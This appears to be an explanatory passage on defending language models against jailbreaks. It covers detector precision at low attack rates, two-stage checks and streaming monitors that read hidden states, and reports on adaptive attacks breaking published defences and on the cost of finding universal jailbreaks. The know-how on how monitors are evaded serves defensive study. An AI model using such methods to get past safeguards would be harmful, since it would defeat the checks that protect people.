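The harmless prompts in existing tests are not enough to establish whether uncertainty is a sign of a disguised attack. Chen and colleagues used conversations, reasoning problems and language-understanding tasks. In Candogan and colleagues' tests on Llama-2 and Vicuna, 2,000 of the 2,400 harmless prompts were short factual questions, whose answers can often begin naturally in only a few ways. A more demanding test would compare harmless requests for fiction with harmful requests presented as fiction, matched for length and style.

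## False alarms, informed attackers and use in deployed systems

Chen and colleagues tested FJD on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary use, so a detector that does well in such a test can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

### Why rare attacks make false positives costly

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks. If its detector performs as SPD did on GPT-4, it will catch 85% of the attacks and wrongly flag 9.5% of the harmless requests. That is 85 attacks and about 9,490 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be attacks.

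The share of flags that are right is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When $\pi$ is small, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. A perfect detection rate would add only 15 correct flags in this example. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 9.5% to about 0.085%.

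A detector with low precision can still be useful if the attacks it stops would do enough harm. If the service refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 112 harmless requests for each attack it stops. That could be reasonable to keep the model from helping with a biological weapon, but not to keep it from writing an offensive joke.

### A second check or a milder response

The service can send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests. About 77 attacks and 95 harmless requests would remain flagged, so 45% of the final flags would be right. The slower check would run on fewer than 10% of requests, but it could not recover the 15 attacks that the first detector missed.

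The 1% figure is probably optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second check have already misled one detector. A crime novelist's question may well mislead both. Pairing detectors that use different information should help. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, compared separate classifiers that read text with a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states. Two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's. The comparison used jailbreak attempts, so it is only indirect evidence about false alarms.

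*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, tests the two-step arrangement on answers to ordinary instructions. The first detector flagged 0.215% of the answers. After a second model reviewed those, the service would have blocked 0.056%, or 16 answers. On a set of jailbreaks, the second step raised the average score only from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely by removing false alarms.

A milder response to flagged requests does less harm when the flag is wrong. For example, the service could add a safety reminder to flagged requests, as SafeRemind does, and leave the model to answer or refuse. If the reminder stopped half of the flagged attacks and caused refusals of 5% of the flagged harmless requests, the service would refuse about 11 harmless requests per attack stopped, instead of 112. These percentages are invented, and the real number of harmless requests refused could be higher, since SafeRemind more than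 quadrupled one model's refusals of harmless but sensitive prompts.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculations above assume that the detection rate stays at 85%, but attackers can change their methods when an attack fails. An adaptive evaluation therefore tests a defence with attacks designed to defeat it, usually by people who know how it works.

To see why this matters, let $s(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against a defence. A determined attacker will look for the best attack in the set $A$ of all possible attacks, while a fixed test covers only a small subset $S$. Since

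$$\max_{a \in S} s(a) \le \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

a fixed test can only underestimate the best attack. If the strongest attack in the test succeeds 2% of the time, the defence stops at most 98% of attempts by the strongest possible attacker, and perhaps far fewer. The robustness that a fixed test reports is thus an upper bound. An adaptive test also gives an upper bound, but usually a tighter one because the testers search for the strongest attack.

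The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

Most of the 12 defences were designed against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes for another user. The two designed mainly against jailbreaks did no better, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. Four of the defences were separate detectors, including Google's commercial product Model Armor. Attacks got past three of these more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

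People were still better at this than programs. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and also ran an automated search on some of the tasks. The search succeeded on 69% of those tasks, and the participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

These tests favoured the attackers, who had large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, an automated attack that received the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They assumed, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the defence's design, so that a defence could not pass just because the attacker didn't know how it worked. Their results do not show what a typical criminal would achieve, and the researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

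None of the 12 defences uses the model's token probabilities during the answer, so the study does not directly measure methods such as FJD or LightDefense. But many of those methods, like SPD, share a weakness that Nasr and colleagues identify, which is that they learn from known attacks and depend on new attacks being similar. FJD did no better than guessing when attackers had full access to it. Nobody has published a comparable test for most of the other defences that act during decoding.

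### Secrecy, account limits and layered checks

One reply is that real attackers rarely have these advantages. A company can keep its detector secret, close accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms and combine several checks. Each of these measures can make a successful attack slower and more expensive, though none makes it impossible.

Keeping a defence's design secret seems to help only somewhat. Nasr and colleagues attacked one prompt-injection defence and succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time when they did know. This is a single defence, but it shows that an attacker can get past a detector without knowing how it works.

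Account limits could make a larger difference, because attackers usually need several tries. If a detector independently has an 85% chance of flagging each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts escapes detection is 80%. If the company closes the account at the third flag, the chance that an attempt escapes before the closure is 39%. An attempt that escapes detection may still fail for other reasons. The limit is less effective if the company cannot recognise a new account opened by the same person.

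Account limits like this one work only if the detector rarely flags harmless users. At a false-positive rate of 9.5%, a harmless user who sends 50 requests has an 87% chance of reaching three flags, again assuming that flags are independent. At 0.05%, the chance is about 2 in a million.

Combining detectors helps most when they miss different attacks. Two detectors that each miss 15% of attacks would together miss about 2% if their errors were independent. But an attacker who knows about both can look for an attack that defeats both, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined.

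A disguise can also make the answer less useful. Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two kinds of attack that disguised both the question and the answer. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Monitors that follow the answer as it appears

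A streaming monitor checks an answer while the model is writing it. Two such monitors from 2025, SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream, are separate language models with extra components that classify individual tokens as safe or unsafe. Unlike ProbGuard, they keep checking until the answer ends.

*PGuard* describes a monitor of the same name that leaves the answering model unchanged and reads its hidden states instead of its text. At each token, the monitor combines hidden states from several layers, giving more weight to the layers that seem most informative at that point. Small classifiers then estimate the probability of each kind of harm. One version classifies each token separately, while two others also keep a running summary of earlier tokens.

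The table compares the three monitors in Alibaba's tests. PGuard here is a version with a running summary, built on Qwen3-8B.

| Monitor | What it reads | Average F1 on answers | Answers to ordinary instructions flagged | Answers in real conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | Text | 0.782 | 1.48% | 9.06% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Text | 0.830 | 0.12% | 1.94% |
| PGuard | Hidden states | 0.858 | 0.21% | 4.43% |

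F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, and ranges from 0 to 1. PGuard had the highest F1, but Qwen3Guard-Stream raised fewer false alarms on both kinds of harmless text. Alibaba's researchers ran Qwen3Guard-Stream in a strict mode that treats controversial text as unsafe, so a more lenient setting would probably have flagged even less text.

F1 is also a poor measure of performance in ordinary use, because it depends on how common unsafe examples are in the test. A detector with 85% detection and 9.5% false positives has an F1 of 0.87 when half of the examples are attacks. Its F1 falls below 0.02 when only 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks. The last two columns of the table are a better guide to how often a monitor would interrupt ordinary users, although some of the real conversations may not have been entirely harmless.

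PGuard's main advantage is that it adds little computation, because it reuses numbers that the answering model computes anyway. It slowed a 122-billion-parameter model by about 1% to 2%. The same researchers found that adding a second large model as a guard used as much as 2.7 times the computing resources of the answering model alone.

Of the unsafe answers PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the text and 92.3% within the first 20%. An early flag doesn't prove that the answer was already harmful, because hidden states also carry information about the prompt, and PGuard may partly have been reacting to the request. Reacting to the request would still help to stop attacks, but it could also interrupt a safe answer to a suspicious-sounding question. The tests used fixed sets of jailbreaks, so they don't show how PGuard would perform against attackers who know about it.

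### What the user has seen when the output stops

Stopping an answer partway through is called halting. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, give a formal definition. Let $x_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of an answer. A selection function $g(x_{\le t})$ equals 1 if the model may show the next token and 0 if it must stop. In practice, $g$ usually compares a monitor's score with a threshold. The halting step is

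$$\rho = \min\{t \ge 0 : g(x_{\le t}) = 0\} + 1$$

If $g$ never equals 0, $\rho$ is infinite and the user receives the whole answer. Otherwise, the user receives the tokens before position $\rho$, the service withholds token $\rho$, and the model never generates the rest.

Suppose a full answer would have 200 tokens, with harmful instructions from token 41 to token 160. If the monitor first flags the answer after 60 tokens, $\rho$ is 61 and the user has seen 60 tokens, 20 of them harmful. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use two measures for such results. Token coverage is the share of the full answer that the user receives, here 30%. Selective risk is the share of the received text that is harmful, here 33%, compared with 60% for the full answer.

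A stricter threshold usually blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, so a service has to balance the two. Bar-Shalom and colleagues studied this trade-off for false statements. In one test, their monitor cut the rate of unsupported claims by more than 43%, while users still received 90% of the text on average, and 73% of the answers in full.

Selective risk is less suitable for harmful instructions, because twenty tokens might contain the one fact an attacker was missing or only a list of ordinary tools. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test halting on jailbreaks. Their jailbreak test used only the prompt, with the same optimised suffix every time, and the better version of their monitor had an average AUC of just 0.65 on models it had not been trained on.

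Removing text from the screen after an alarm does not help if the user has already read or copied it. A service can reduce this problem by delaying the text slightly. If it always held back the latest 20 tokens in the example above, the user would have seen only the first 40, none of them harmful. At 50 tokens per second, every answer would start 0.4 seconds later but then appear at its normal speed.

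A slower monitor needs a longer delay. TrajGuard took an average of 86 tokens to stop attacks that used nested fiction, or 1.7 seconds at the same speed. Even PGuard's early flags can come too late without a delay, because ten per cent of a 1,000-token answer is 100 tokens, enough for several sentences.

### What developers say they deploy

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a deployed defence. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which the company calls a constitution. The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations with Claude. It also required 23% more computation.

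The first system checked the prompt and the answer separately. Further testing showed that some attacks could make each look harmless on its own. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore introduced a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. This worked better but used more compute, so the researchers added a lighter classifier to decide which conversations needed the combined check. In the final version, the lighter classifier is a probe that reads the model's hidden states.

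The table compares the four designs. The researchers count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer (older system) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
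| One classifier for both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs 3.5% as much as the older one, not 3.5% of the cost of running Claude. If the older system in this comparison also added 23% to the cost of running Claude, the final one would add about 0.8%.

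Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. That is at most 50 flags per 100,000 requests, including any correct ones, compared with about 9,575 in the example that used SPD's error rates. But the two systems have very different jobs. Anthropic's checks only for help with a few kinds of weapon, which most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with.

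Anthropic's researchers compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the first paper, but the table shows a smaller improvement. Their own version of the older system refused 0.073% of real traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is that the final system needs less computation.

The evidence of greater robustness is also limited. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, and a difference this large from the older system would occur by chance about one time in seven. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final system, and none found an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find such attacks on the third design in the table, though they needed considerable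 effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's paper also briefly describes OpenAI's approach, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology. A second check, which uses more compute, runs only if it does. Anthropic's first step instead looks for signs of a jailbreak.

Neither description mentions uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. Other developers may still use it, as may Anthropic and OpenAI in safeguards they have not described. But a company that runs its own model has a good reason to prefer hidden states. They take little computation to read and, as Candogan and colleagues found, can contain information that the token probabilities lose.

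### Comparing the safeguards of released models

Developers usually test their own safeguards in their own way, which makes the results hard to compare. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the same attacks on four leading models and published the results in July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers built a tool that automatically combined known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts. They estimated how much an attacker using the tool would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

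The cost of finding a jailbreak varied between models by a factor of more than 100. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for computer crime alone. The researchers also jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

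FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. This supports the argument that layers raise an attacker's costs, but the test measured whole systems, so it cannot show how much any one layer contributed. The cost estimates are also for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so a skilled attacker might spend much less than estimated.

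An attacker can also move to another model after a refusal, as one user in the Cisco Talos logs did. FAR.AI therefore argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable models that attackers can reach.

Newer models have since replaced all four. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. Gemini's figure for biological weapons was 6.2%. Small differences can matter when attackers try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once at a rate of 1.4%, and a 95% chance at 5.7%. The real chances are probably lower, because safeguards that stop an attack once will often stop similar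 ones.

Gray Swan's figures count only successful attacks, so a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that avoids this problem. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The index currently covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement.

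Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, in order to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. People who download a model can also leave out any defence that acts during decoding, because they control the software that produces the answer.
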